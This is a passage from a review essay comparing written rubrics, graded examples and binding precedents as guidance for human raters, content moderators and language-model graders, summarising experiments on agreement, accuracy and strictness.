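Raters placed about a quarter of the texts above the benchmark text at 115 when they compared pairs, but only about a tenth when they used the scale. The shares placed below the text at 85 were a third and 14 per cent respectively. Raters using the scale seem to have kept towards the middle, which psychometricians call central tendency. If a school gave a merit to every text better than the benchmark at 115, more than twice as many children would earn one under comparative judgement as under the scale, though both methods rank the children in nearly the same order.

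The scores from paired comparisons also suggest a fault in the benchmarks. The benchmarks were supposed to be 15 points apart, but in those scores the texts at 85 and 100 were separated by only four points. A rater trying to place a slightly weak text between those two had very little difference to judge by.

Since comparisons alone can't set a pass mark, several researchers propose using the methods in sequence. A group of raters first compares many texts in pairs to produce a scale. The organisers then choose benchmark texts at well-spaced points on that scale, and individual raters score new work against them.

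### Counting features

An earlier Dutch study, Schoonen's *Schrijfvaardigheidsmetingen*, comes closer to comparing examples with written rules. Raters scored pupils' texts either with essay scales, which use sample essays to show the range of quality, or with strict scoring guides, which told raters what to count. The scoring guides were more reliable overall and for content and organisation, but the two methods were equally reliable for language use.

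That result favours written criteria on the qualities that Sadler thought hardest to put into words. It is less surprising because raters using a counting guide check points of content, such as whether a letter states the problem, makes a request and gives the company an address. Two raters can agree on these points without agreeing on whether the letter is any good. Schoonen still recommended essay scales, especially for language use, because he thought the strict methods lost too much validity. His own check on validity, however, concerned the writing tasks. More restrictive tasks gave proficient writers little chance to stand out, particularly in content and organisation. It seems plausible that counting hides excellence in a similar way, but that would need its own test.

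How much structure raters need also depends on their expertise. *The assessment of writing ability* reports three studies, published in 1997, in which lay and expert readers both scored content reliably. Experts scored language use more reliably, but lay readers matched them when the assignment was more restrictive. Expertise mattered most when the task and the scoring instructions left readers relatively free. Strict criteria may therefore help an expert more when the judges are outsiders than when they are colleagues.

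There is little evidence from older pupils. *Invloed van beoordelingsmethoden op interbeoordelaarsbetrouwbaarheid* (Plattel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis on a trial for a Dutch national survey, found signs that raters agreed with each other more when they used reference texts than when they used an analytic form. But agreement was weak under both methods, and there were few pairs of ratings to compare.

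### Examiners who already have a mark scheme

The raters in most of these experiments were students. Professional examiners in England work from a mark scheme that describes each level of answer and gives its range of marks. In *'Tools for the trade'*, Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002) tested whether sample scripts add anything to such a scheme. One group of GCSE English examiners had no sample scripts, a second had scripts from the middle of each level's range of marks, and a third had scripts that only just reached each level. The scripts came with the principal examiner's marks and the reasons for them.

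The samples did not significantly affect accuracy, measured as the size of the gap between an examiner's marks and the principal examiner's. However, examiners who had seen scripts from the middle of each level marked more severely than the other two groups. Similarly, Judges S and L were equally far from the physician's scores but in opposite directions.

Examiners probably treated the middling script as the minimum for its level, so work that barely qualified seemed to belong one level down. If the physician's only example of a 3 were unusually good, her judges might hold back adequate drafts for the same reason. Sadler's advice to collect examples near the boundary would avoid this. Examiners who saw borderline scripts were no stricter than those who saw none, but they were also no more accurate.

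In a second experiment, 45 history examiners all had a mark scheme. Some attended a meeting where the principal examiner ruled on how to interpret it, some attended a meeting that decided by consensus, and some had no meeting. The groups' marking was about equally consistent. AQA, the exam board that took part in both experiments, summarizes them in *What makes marking reliable*, which concludes that neither sample scripts nor discussion improved reliability.

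The examiners thought these things helped. Thirty-five of the historians later rated how useful each was for standardising marking, on a scale of 1 to 7. The mark scheme and the meeting both averaged 6.25, sample scripts 5.40 and discussion with other examiners 5.17. They may have been wrong, but they also had years of experience in teaching and marking. Greatorex and colleagues suggest that this shared experience, together with the mark scheme, was enough to keep the historians consistent. If so, examples would add little for examiners who had learned the standard years before, but could still help newcomers.

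### Practice with feedback

A new rater can study an essay marked 4, agree with the mark, and never find out that he or she would have given it a 5. Scoring the essay before seeing the correct mark reveals the error. A trainee who does this with 20 essays and scores 15 of them too high learns that he or she tends to be too lenient, which studying marked essays alone could not have shown.

In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) gave a short training session to people with little or no experience of rating. They scored 20 essays and learned the correct score immediately after each. The 14 trainees who were accurate enough in this session then scored other essays, and Attali compared them with 16 experienced raters.

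Training on 20 essays takes little time, so the design would suit an expert who needs judges quickly. But even a perfect match between the two groups would not show how much the trainees learned from the feedback. Some may have passed because they already judged essays much as the experts did, and they would have passed without feedback. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would have to show two groups the same 20 essays with the same scores, ask only one group to guess each score before seeing it, and keep everyone in the analysis, including those who did badly.

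Greatorex and colleagues review earlier research on feedback for examiners of English as a foreign language, which had mixed results. Wigglesworth found in 1993 that examiners became more consistent and less biased after feedback. Shaw found in 2002 that repeated rounds of training and feedback did not increase agreement among examiners, though they had agreed well from the start. Both results could be true if feedback helps mainly when examiners disagree a lot to begin with.

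Norway's experience is a reason not to expect too much of rater training. The government dropped its first national writing test in 2006 because raters had disagreed too much, then funded a panel of teachers to rate more consistently. *Teachers as raters* (Skar and Jølle, 2017) describes the training. The panel met for two or three days at a time, seven times in the first two years and twice a year after that. Teachers heard lectures on the rating scales, the benchmark texts and pupils' work that had been hard to assess. They then rated 40 to 50 texts per workshop in changing pairs, so that no pair could develop its own habits.

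In the first autumn, single ratings had a reliability of 0.46. Five years after the panel began, Skar and Jølle had eight of its teachers score the same 50 texts on six scales. They still found large variation among the teachers, who had written criteria, benchmark texts and years of discussion to draw on. The programme may have helped even so, because three of the eight had been members for only two years and there was no untrained group for comparison.

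### Why writers are not judges

Teachers also give rubrics and sample essays to students, and advocates of each often cite the results. Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues (2013), in *Mind the gap!*, ran an experiment with 100 American undergraduates who had drafted a short research proposal on child development. Each student received a rubric, three sample proposals (weak, average and excellent) or both, and had five days to revise. The rubric described three levels of performance on each of ten criteria. Two of the experimenters scored all the drafts out of 30:

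| Material received | Students | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 |
| Sample proposals | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 |

All three groups improved a great deal, and the rubric alone worked best. The university's ethics board would not allow a group without materials, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

The scorers used the same rubric that two of the groups had received, so those students could see exactly what would earn points, which might explain the scores. Lipnevich and colleagues doubted this explanation because students with both the rubric and the samples did no better than those with only the samples. But students with both reported concentrating on the excellent proposal, and some paid more attention to it than to the rubric. If they hardly used the rubric, knowing how they would be scored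 could not have helped them much. The scores fit both the shared-rubric explanation and the researchers' own, which is that a rubric makes students examine their drafts, while a sample encourages imitation.

A later experiment by the same lead researcher had less clear results. In *Unraveling the effects of rubrics and exemplars on student writing performance* (Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro, 2022), the ranking of the materials varied across three measures of high school students' performance.

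Neither result can settle which materials a judge should have, because writers and judges use them for different purposes. A writer needs only one way to produce good work. In the 2013 experiment, students with samples said they ignored the weak and average proposals. "Why waste time on weak ones?" one of them asked. That makes sense for someone revising a draft, but a judge also has to assess weak and average work, as well as excellent work that looks nothing like the sample. The proposals these students skipped may therefore be the most useful ones for a judge.

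A student who follows an incomplete rubric to the letter will probably still write a better proposal, but judges who follow it to the letter will all miss what it leaves out.

### Agreement and validity

Scores are reliable if different raters would give much the same ones, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Judges who overlook the same things can therefore give scores that are reliable but not valid. For example, raters who scored essays only by counting commas would agree almost exactly, but their scores would not measure the quality of the writing.

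Researchers often look for evidence of validity by checking whether different methods produce similar scores. Random error lowers any correlation, so Bouwer and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the correlation *r* between two methods by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}}$$

After the correction, benchmark scores correlated with overall impressions at 1.00 for the candy letters and 0.96 for the Smurf letters, so the graded letters do not seem to have changed what raters valued. Benchmark scores correlated with checklist scores at 0.93 for the candy letters but only 0.73 for the Smurf letters, so on the Smurf topic the checklist measured something partly different from what readers meant by a good letter.

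The correlations cannot show whether the checklist or the readers were right. The checklist may have missed whatever made some Smurf letters persuasive, or readers may have let fluent prose distract them from a missing address. None of these experiments included an outside test, such as asking people who handle complaints which letters they would act on. The raters were also students from the same department who had the same criteria, so any tastes they shared would have raised both their agreement and the correlation between methods.

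Using benchmark texts also assumes that the people who chose them placed them correctly on the scale. Bouwer and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 means a child is an average writer only if somebody has first standardised the benchmarks on a suitable population. The scale also does not define which score is good enough. Among the experiments that varied whether raters saw examples, only the one with GCSE English examiners measured how close raters came to an expert's scores, and the sample scripts did not help in that experiment.

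## Past decisions against written rules in content moderation

Online moderators leave a large record of decisions on ordinary cases, and few essay examiners have a comparable record. Chen and Zhang used such records to compare past decisions with written rules as guidance for judges, and gave the same tasks to people and a language model. They scored each judge against the decisions the judge was supposed to reproduce, which most of the essay experiments did not do.

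### Fifteen cases and a vote

In this method, software converts each new comment into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and retrieves the 15 past comments with the closest embeddings. The judge reads each of these with the decision it received and marks whether it applies as a precedent. The most common decision among the marked cases becomes the verdict, and the nearest case breaks any tie.

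Suppose a judge marks five of the 15 comments, and moderators had removed three of those and kept two. The new comment must then be removed, whatever the judge thinks of it, so the precedents are binding in this sense. People in the control group instead read the community's guidelines, ticked any that applied, and decided for themselves whether to remove the comment.

Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they frequented. The communities were r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the moderators had done. Another 60 people, recruited from a crowd-work platform, rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They were in two groups, both of which had seen toxic posts online and one of which had also been targeted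 by them. The correct rating was the average from earlier raters with the same experience, rounded to a whole number.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, did the same tasks, and the company's text-embedding-3-large handled the retrieval. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the guidelines, in percentage points:

| Group | People bound by precedents | People free to decide | GPT-4 Turbo bound by precedents |
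|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | +16.7 | not significant | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 | not significant | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | not significant | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | not significant | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 | +10.6 (not significant) |

In four of the five groups, binding precedents beat the guidelines by 16.0 to 23.3 points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 for the model. These gains are large, but the samples were small. People judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch. If three people judged it under each condition, as planned, its 23.3-point gain is seven more correct verdicts out of 30.

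The GPT-4 Turbo comparison was also uneven for a reason unrelated to precedent. The model applied the guidelines in a single call but assessed each of the 15 cases in a separate call, so the vote could average out some of its random errors.

### Showing cases or binding judges to them

The middle column of figures comes from a question at the end of the task, which asked each person for a personal verdict after they had marked the precedents. This verdict could contradict the precedents. Chen and Zhang therefore had two verdicts from the same person on the same comment, after reading the same cases. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, the personal verdicts were not significantly more accurate than the verdicts of people with guidelines.

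If this result holds up, showing judges examples may achieve little on its own. People evidently recognised that a past removal was relevant but sometimes still kept the new comment. They may have trusted their own standard more, or understood the moderators' standard and disagreed with it, since Chen and Zhang recruited them as community users, not moderators. Either way, their judgments of which cases were alike were more useful than their verdicts, much as Sadler's view of comparison would predict.

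The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because Chen and Zhang compared each kind of verdict with the guidelines but reported no direct test of bound verdicts against free ones. One gain can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance, especially with so few comments.

In r/AmItheAsshole the order was reversed, and free verdicts were about 17 points more accurate than bound ones. Chen and Zhang point out that its moderators were lenient even in doubtful cases, which might blur the difference between rules and precedents but does not explain why free verdicts were so much more accurate. Perhaps the software matched comments by topic, such as quarrels about weddings, while moderators removed them for reasons unrelated to the topic. The retrieved cases would then be poor precedents, but a reader could still learn from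 them how lenient the moderators were.

Professional judges also depart from precedents when they can. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o on a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Both experiments varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. On average, the judges discounted the precedent and favoured the sympathetic defendant, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o followed the precedent, as law students had done, and *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that other leading models behaved similarly.

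Making precedents binding may therefore matter more for experienced people than for models. Chen and Zhang could not check this because the full set of cases did not fit into GPT-4 Turbo's context window, so they tested the model only with binding precedents. Current models could easily read 15 comments at once.

### Nearest neighbours

The verdict in Chen and Zhang's method can be written as

$$\hat{d}(x) = \operatorname{mode}\{\, d_i : i \in N_k(x),\; m_i = 1 \,\}$$

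where *N*ₖ(*x*) is the set of the *k* past cases nearest to the new case *x*, *d*ᵢ is the decision on case *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the judge marked that case as a precedent. If every *m*ᵢ is 1, the judge drops out and the formula describes nearest-neighbour classification, one of the oldest methods in machine learning. A judge who marks nothing doesn't prevent a verdict either, since the nearest case then decides.

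Some of the gain may therefore have come from the retrieval software rather than anyone's judgement. Chen and Zhang plot the accuracy of an unfiltered vote for comparison but report no test of whether their judges beat it. That test would show how much the marking step contributes. It could contribute a lot, because when a window contains both kept and removed comments, judges can reach either verdict depending on which cases they mark.

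They also estimated how many cases a judge needs by discarding the marks on more distant cases. Accuracy levelled off at three cases for the toxicity raters who had not been targets and at five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. The differences in accuracy between neighbouring case counts were not significant, and results with one or three cases were erratic. For people, these numbers are only estimates, because the participants had read all 15 cases before marking any.

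*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, that replaces the judge with a vote among past cases. For each new post, it retrieves 16 past posts from a library of 40,000 and counts a vote from each one that is similar enough. If none is, a person decides. The test posts concerned hostility between men and women, and expert moderators had sorted them into four levels of risk. Averaged over the levels, the vote classified 84 per cent of posts correctly. A language model that was given retrieved cases from the same library but made its own decision classified 65 per cent correctly, and the same model with only the written policy classified 50 per cent correctly.

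This result supports binding less strongly than it appears to, because the voting system had other advantages. Lu and colleagues had trained a separate model on 100,000 annotated posts to pick out each post's main claim and most telling phrases before the comparison. They had also tuned how similar a new post had to be to each past case for that case to vote. In a simpler test with only safe and unsafe posts, retrieving cases by raw text cut the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct from 88 to 67 per cent. A vote among precedents works only if the software measures similarity the way moderators judge it, which is Hart's problem of relevant likeness in another form.

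### What cases reveal about strictness

Chen and Zhang drew the precedents and the correct answers from the same datasets, so fifteen precedents also show how often moderators choose each verdict. A reader can't tell from the guidelines whether moderators remove one comment in 20 or one in two.

Chen and Zhang chose communities without a strong skew towards keeping or removing, so a judge could not score well just by repeating the more common verdict. But a judge given only guidelines might have expected removals to be rare and kept far too much. Past cases would show the actual rate. In the toxicity task, they would also show that averages of several people's ratings seldom reach 1 or 5. Knowing how strict to be is part of a standard, as the benchmark letters showed, but if the cases convey only that, a sentence giving the removal rate could replace them.

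Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether precedents do more than this. They used two models, Jev and Laya, that read text as a language model does but return only a choice or a number. Each model received a full list of rules, either alone or with five similar past decisions, and had to name the broken rule or say that there was none. The possible answers were the same in both conditions. The table shows how often the models were exactly right:

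| Test | Jev, rules | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider Reddit test | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Exactly half of the Reddit comments broke a rule, so a model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50 per cent. In the six large communities, the cases raised the share of violations that Jev detected from 60 to 74 per cent, while the share of acceptable comments it cleared stayed at 68 per cent. A change in strictness alone would have moved both figures, so the cases had made Jev better at telling which comments broke the rules.

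With past cases, Laya often changed only how strict it was. Mazzoni and Failla used a set of tweets that had no written rules and measured how often each model scored a random offensive tweet above a random harmless one. With past cases, this rate rose from 79 to 82 per cent for Jev but fell from 80 to 70 per cent for Laya as it flagged more tweets. Past cases can therefore make a judge worse at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable content, and an experiment that reports only accuracy may not reveal this.

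Jev's results also bear on whether rules add anything to cases, which the Databricks study left open. When Jev had the cases and could choose only among the rules broken in them, adding the written rules lowered its exact accuracy by 1.4 points in the six communities and by 0.1 in the other two tests. With Facebook's policies, it scored 50.9 per cent when given the policy names and 52.5 per cent when arbitrary codes replaced them. None of these precedents were binding, so simply showing cases was enough to help this model.

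### Better rules

The guidelines in Chen and Zhang's experiment were a weak baseline. For Reddit, they were the rules each community had published, which no expert had refined for the purpose. For toxicity, Chen and Zhang had separated two groups of raters because they rate differently, but both groups received the same list, adapted from the dataset's original instructions, which could not convey both groups' standards.

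Published rules are often a poor guide to what moderators do. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on 97 Reddit communities. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses violations or flags harmless comments. ChatGPT scored 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each community's past decisions scored 0.81. In r/Games, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.57 to 0.70, but the trained model scored 0.85.

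The past decisions reflected criteria that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. In r/politics, the phrase "do you speak english" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment, because users wrote it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Moderators could write that criterion into a rule, though, and a fair test of written rules would give them the chance to do so.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, came closer to such a test, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They started with one-sentence definitions of nine kinds of harm, then added either the platform's principles and detailed notes on scope and exceptions, or past moderation decisions. The models had been flagging posts far too often. The detailed notes roughly halved the rate of flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. On a random sample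 of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the best set of examples.

That near tie suggests that better guidelines would have closed much of the gap in Chen and Zhang's experiment. The result is imprecise because the scores depend on about 27 unsafe posts, which made up only 2.7 per cent of the random posts. The examples may also have been at a disadvantage because they carried Bluesky's own verdicts, while the correct answers came from the researchers, who judged 16 per cent of a sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be safe. Because the verdicts and the answers came from different sources, however, the examples could not simply reveal the base rate in the answers.

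Judges did worst when their examples were the posts most similar to the new one, the method Chen and Zhang used. Across ten models, they wrongly flagged 28.7 per cent of safe posts in the random sample, compared with 17.2 per cent when given random examples and 13.6 per cent when given typical examples of each harm. For every new post, the system retrieved the ten nearest flagged posts in each of the nine categories but only ten safe ones, so even a harmless post was shown with 90 similar posts that Bluesky had flagged. The typical examples came in the same proportions, so the imbalance cannot fully explain the errors, but the close resemblance probably made it more misleading. Lu and colleagues warn of a related problem, that common labels can dominate a vote if the library is unbalanced.

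Examples also cost more to use. Majumdar and colleagues paid 2.7 times as much to run Gemini 3.5 with the typical examples as with the full policy. For GPT-5.6, the examples cost 32 times as much as the policy.

Making rules more detailed also has limits. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 93 moderation rules and the relations between them, such as one rule affecting another. The models could often spot the relevant evidence but failed to combine the rules into a justified decision, and spelling out the rules did not reliably fix this.

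### When the record is wrong or out of date

In all these comparisons, judges score higher for matching what moderators did, which may differ from what moderators would decide on reflection. According to *Venire* (2024), many moderators get little introduction to the role and learn a community's norms as they go, and only two studies had directly measured how often moderators disagree. If the moderators of r/Games habitually removed a harmless kind of joke, precedents would lead judges to remove it too. Chen and Zhang would count those removals as correct and mark down a judge who applied the published rule properly.

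A record of past decisions also goes out of date when the standard changes. Lu and colleagues tested a policy revision that changed the correct label for a fifth of their posts. With the new labels in the library, the vote was still right for 83 per cent of posts, averaged over the levels of risk. But someone would have had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases, if the changes were spread evenly.

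## Language models given rubrics or graded examples

A teacher who wants a language model to grade homework usually has a marking scheme and a pile of graded answers, but rarely 40,000 past decisions to search. Either the scheme or the graded answers can go into the prompt. The two are easy to compare, because the same model can grade the same answers twice without the first attempt affecting the second. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, and their results differ, largely because some rubrics and some examples are much more informative than others.

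### A rubric against fifteen examples

In *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, mark short answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Every prompt contained the question, a model solution and the student's answer. Some prompts also included one to five randomly chosen graded examples for each label. Others included a rubric written for that question instead of examples.

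On ISTUDIO, a set of answers from American statistics students, the rubric did about 10 per cent better than even 15 examples. On CLASSIFIES, a newer statistics set, it did about 8 per cent better. But on ASAP, a set of answers by American schoolchildren to science and English questions, the rubric tied with two examples per label for the worst result. The judge with two examples per label did no better on ASAP than the judge with none, so Wei and colleagues' statement that each additional example improved accuracy can't have been true there.

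The rubrics themselves suggest why the results split. One ISTUDIO question asks how to decide, from a note-identification test, whether a music student has a good ear. One ASAP question asks how the author of an article organises it. In shortened form, their rubrics are:

| Score | ISTUDIO: does the student have a good ear? | ASAP: how does the author organise the article? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Names or paraphrases a suitable statistical test, such as a binomial test | Meets all the requirements of the task, with relevant information from the text |
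| 1 | Relies on the share of notes identified without any test, or names an unsuitable test | Meets some requirements, but some information is too general, too simple or unsupported |
| 0 | Relies on a single note or on something other than the notes identified correctly, or is incoherent | Contains information that is inaccurate, incomplete or missing |

The ASAP rubric would fit almost any question about any article. A judge who reads it still doesn't know how the author organised the article in question, or what counts as "too general". Sadler found the same fault in words like "moderate". The ISTUDIO rubric is closer to his eye-protector standard, because a judge can usually tell whether an answer includes a binomial test.

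Wei and colleagues measured this difference by comparing the embedding of each rubric with that of the model solution. The average similarity was 0.61 for CLASSIFIES, 0.52 for ISTUDIO and only 0.23 for ASAP, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Three datasets are too few to prove that specific wording made the difference, and ASAP also had younger pupils and questions on more subjects. Even models trained on thousands of marked ASAP answers reached only 73 per cent accuracy, against 83 to 87 per cent on the statistics sets, so ASAP was harder to grade by any method.

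The ISTUDIO comparison also favoured the rubric because its human markers had worked from the same one, so the judge received much of the rule that had produced the correct labels. An expert who already has such a rule should give it to the judge. The result is weaker evidence about an expert who grades by feel and writes a rubric afterwards.

### When there are enough examples

The models trained on marked answers were RoBERTa and Longformer, two small language models that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned, meaning that they adjusted the models' weights to reproduce the human labels. Adding the rubric to the input made little difference:

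| Dataset | Fine-tuned, without rubric | Fine-tuned, with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ISTUDIO | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| CLASSIFIES | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| ASAP | 73.1% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o-mini with the ISTUDIO rubric scored 79.6 per cent, about seven points below the fine-tuned model. ISTUDIO has 6,532 answers to only six questions, so the fine-tuned model could learn each question's standard from hundreds of marked answers, which left little for a rubric to add. The rubric did beat a handful of random examples in a prompt, but an expert with hundreds of graded answers to the same question may do better to train a model on them.

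The prompted judge didn't fully follow a good rubric either. Wei and colleagues examined 50 answers from each statistics set on which GPT-4o-mini and the human marker disagreed, and sided with the human on 76 per cent of the ISTUDIO answers and 90 per cent of the CLASSIFIES answers. The judge's explanations often cited clarity or style (46 and 76 per cent of the time), although it was prompted to put understanding of the concepts first.

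### Strict with rubrics, lenient with examples

Accuracy can hide a change in strictness, as it did for Judges S and L. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants had graded 670 answers to 36 questions. Each question had one to four criteria, and six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, decided which criteria each answer met. Every model was given the correct answer, along with the rubric, up to ten graded examples, or both.

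The models credited fewer criteria than the teaching assistants did when given only the rubric, and more when given only the examples. When given both, they credited a number in between, which was the closest to the assistants' number. But accuracy was similar across the three kinds of prompt, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Given both, five of the models agreed with the assistants on roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the criteria, and the smallest, Llama-8B, agreed on 75 per cent.

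Poličar and colleagues warn that language models can be "unpredictably pedantic" about the wording of a criterion. A model given only the rubric might reject an answer that lacks an expected phrase, even though a teaching assistant would see that the student understood. Graded examples show the model how much loose wording the teaching assistants accept.

It is harder to explain why the judges given examples graded leniently. Copying the share of good answers among the examples would have made them stricter, because weak answers were probably more common in the prompt than in the class. The team had grouped graded answers by which criteria they met and given each group an equal chance of supplying an example.

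Judges given a rubric can also be too lenient. The judge that Deng and colleagues tested was more lenient than the human markers and often called irrelevant answers partially correct. The judges in the MemAlign study were too generous when they had only a rubric. An expert therefore has to check whether each combination of model and rubric is too strict or too lenient. If the error is consistently in one direction, a correction like the one Sunkavalli used on essays may take less work than collecting examples.

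### Hard questions

The judges did well enough with only the examples on the simpler bioinformatics questions, but they did markedly worse without a rubric on hard and open-ended ones. Poličar and colleagues think this is because most students answer an easy question in one of a few ways, so ten examples will probably include something close to any new answer. Answers to a hard question are longer and vary more, and many will resemble none of the ten.

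This seems to contradict Sadler, who thought that written criteria failed for open-ended work in particular. But the Ljubljana rubrics named themes that an answer had to contain and allotted points to each, rather than listing qualities like coherence. Even when a question has many good answers, those answers may share a few themes, and a judge can look for these in an answer unlike any it has seen.

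The evidence on hard questions comes from only four questions that the team classed as hard and two it classed as open-ended. The rubrics also had an advantage over the examples, because the team refined them using the same answers that later served as the test. It had GPT-4o grade those answers, looked for disagreements with the assistants, and reworded unclear criteria. Major changes were rare, but the examples had no comparable round of improvement.

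High marks may also explain why accuracy barely changed. With each question weighted equally, students earned about 83 per cent of the available points, so a judge that credited nearly everything would have been right most of the time. Such leniency would have reduced accuracy substantially only on the four hard questions, where the average mark was 40 per cent.

### Random and similar examples

Wei and colleagues picked their examples at random, which is a poor way to teach a rule. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, tested whether the choice of examples matters. Their judges scored short answers from 0 to 100 with no examples, with five random examples, or with the five graded answers to the same question whose embeddings were closest to the new answer's. None of the prompts had a rubric or a model solution.

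The table shows GPT-4o's root mean squared error in points. This is the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human's, so large errors count for more:

| Dataset | No examples | Five random | Five similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (data structures) | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| SAF (communication networks) | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| SciEntsBank (school science) | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

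Random examples helped a lot, and similar ones helped more. On the Texas answers, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.64 to 0.80 with random examples and 0.88 with similar ones. A uniform change in strictness would not have affected the correlation, so the examples did more than show how strict to be.

But the judge without examples was a weak baseline. It had no rubric, no correct answer and nothing to show how the instructors used the scale, so almost any information would have helped. When dozens of students answer the same short question, the closest graded answer may also be nearly identical to the new one, so the judge can copy its score. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well copying alone would have worked.

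Similar examples did not always work better than random ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, did slightly better on SAF with random examples (an error of 16.6, against 17.5 with similar ones), though Zhao and colleagues tested it on only 200 answers per dataset. Chu and colleagues gave every judge a rubric and found that retrieving the most similar answers was no better than choosing at random on two of three datasets. Two answers can share most of their words and still deserve different grades. If the retrieved answers all have the same grade, the judge can't learn from them what would have changed it.

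### Searching for the boundary

Chu and colleagues therefore looked for graded answers that resemble each other but have neighbouring scores. The physician's two headache drafts that scored 3 and 4, and differed mainly in how they explained the danger, would make such a pair. Their system, GUIDE, finds a set of examples in four steps:

1. A language model writes a rationale for each graded answer, explaining why it earned its score and not the one above or below. Where experts have written rationales, the system keeps those too.
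2. The judge grades a set of validation answers using different sets of 4 to 16 examples. A statistical model learns from the results which untried sets are most promising, so the judge has to test only 32 sets per round.
3. To create new sets, the system takes the best one so far and adds or swaps in close matches with a neighbouring score.
4. The model rewrites its rationales with the winning set as a guide, and the search begins again. After five rounds, the best set becomes part of the prompt for all new work.

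The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the rubric stayed the same throughout. The table compares GUIDE with the examples that experts had supplied and with BRIDGE, an earlier method that searches for accurate sets without seeking out close pairs:

| Dataset | Experts' examples | BRIDGE | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 69% | 76% | 80% |
| Teacher education | 59% | 66% | 71% |

Searching for a good set of examples raised accuracy by seven points on both datasets. GUIDE added another four or five points, which could have come from the close pairs, the sharper rationales or both. Chu and colleagues say that experts' rationales were not always enough to separate neighbouring grades, but they give no figures for how much each change contributed.

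The third dataset, on electrical interactions in physics, may be the most useful for comparing criteria with examples. It came without expert examples, so the unoptimised judge presumably had only the rubric. That judge scored 74 per cent. Adding random examples raised the score to 75 per cent, while adding GUIDE's examples raised it to 92. If the unoptimised judge did have only the rubric, whether examples add anything to a rubric depends almost entirely on which ones the judge sees.

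The system chose the 16 examples from about 130 to 250 graded responses, four-fifths of each dataset, and tuned them on the same responses. The search cost $5 to $8 per item. The remaining fifth left only 33 to 37 test answers for each chemistry task, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. An expert who can recognise a borderline pair might get part of the benefit by choosing examples by hand, but Chu and colleagues did not test that.

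### Long exam essays

Examples are harder to choose for long work, since two essays on the same topic can differ in dozens of ways. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, grade school-leaving exams from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). Each exam contained two texts, and the judge always had the national rubric, which describes several levels of content, structure, style and language. These are the results for the final grade:

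| Examples added to the rubric | Exact matches | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 0.29 |
| The most similar exam | 30.8% | 0.48 |
| The four most similar | 27.9% | 0.47 |
| The seven most similar | 28.3% | 0.38 |
| The best, an average and the worst exam | 28.0% | 0.46 |
| Best, average and worst, as practice with feedback | 25.7% | 0.40 |
| The same practice, with written reasoning | 32.8% | 0.23 |

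With only the rubric, the judge matched the human grade about as often as random guessing among five grades would, although its kappa shows that its grades partly followed the order of the human ones. Every method in the table that added examples increased exact matches, and all but the last also raised kappa. Retrieving seven similar exams worked no better than retrieving one. Three fixed exams that spanned the range of grades did nearly as well as the single most similar exam, and they are much simpler to use.

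In the practice conditions, the judge graded each sample exam before seeing the correct grade, much as Attali's trainee raters did. The judge awarded the top grade only in these conditions. But using the whole scale also let it make bigger mistakes, and its grades changed with the order of the samples.

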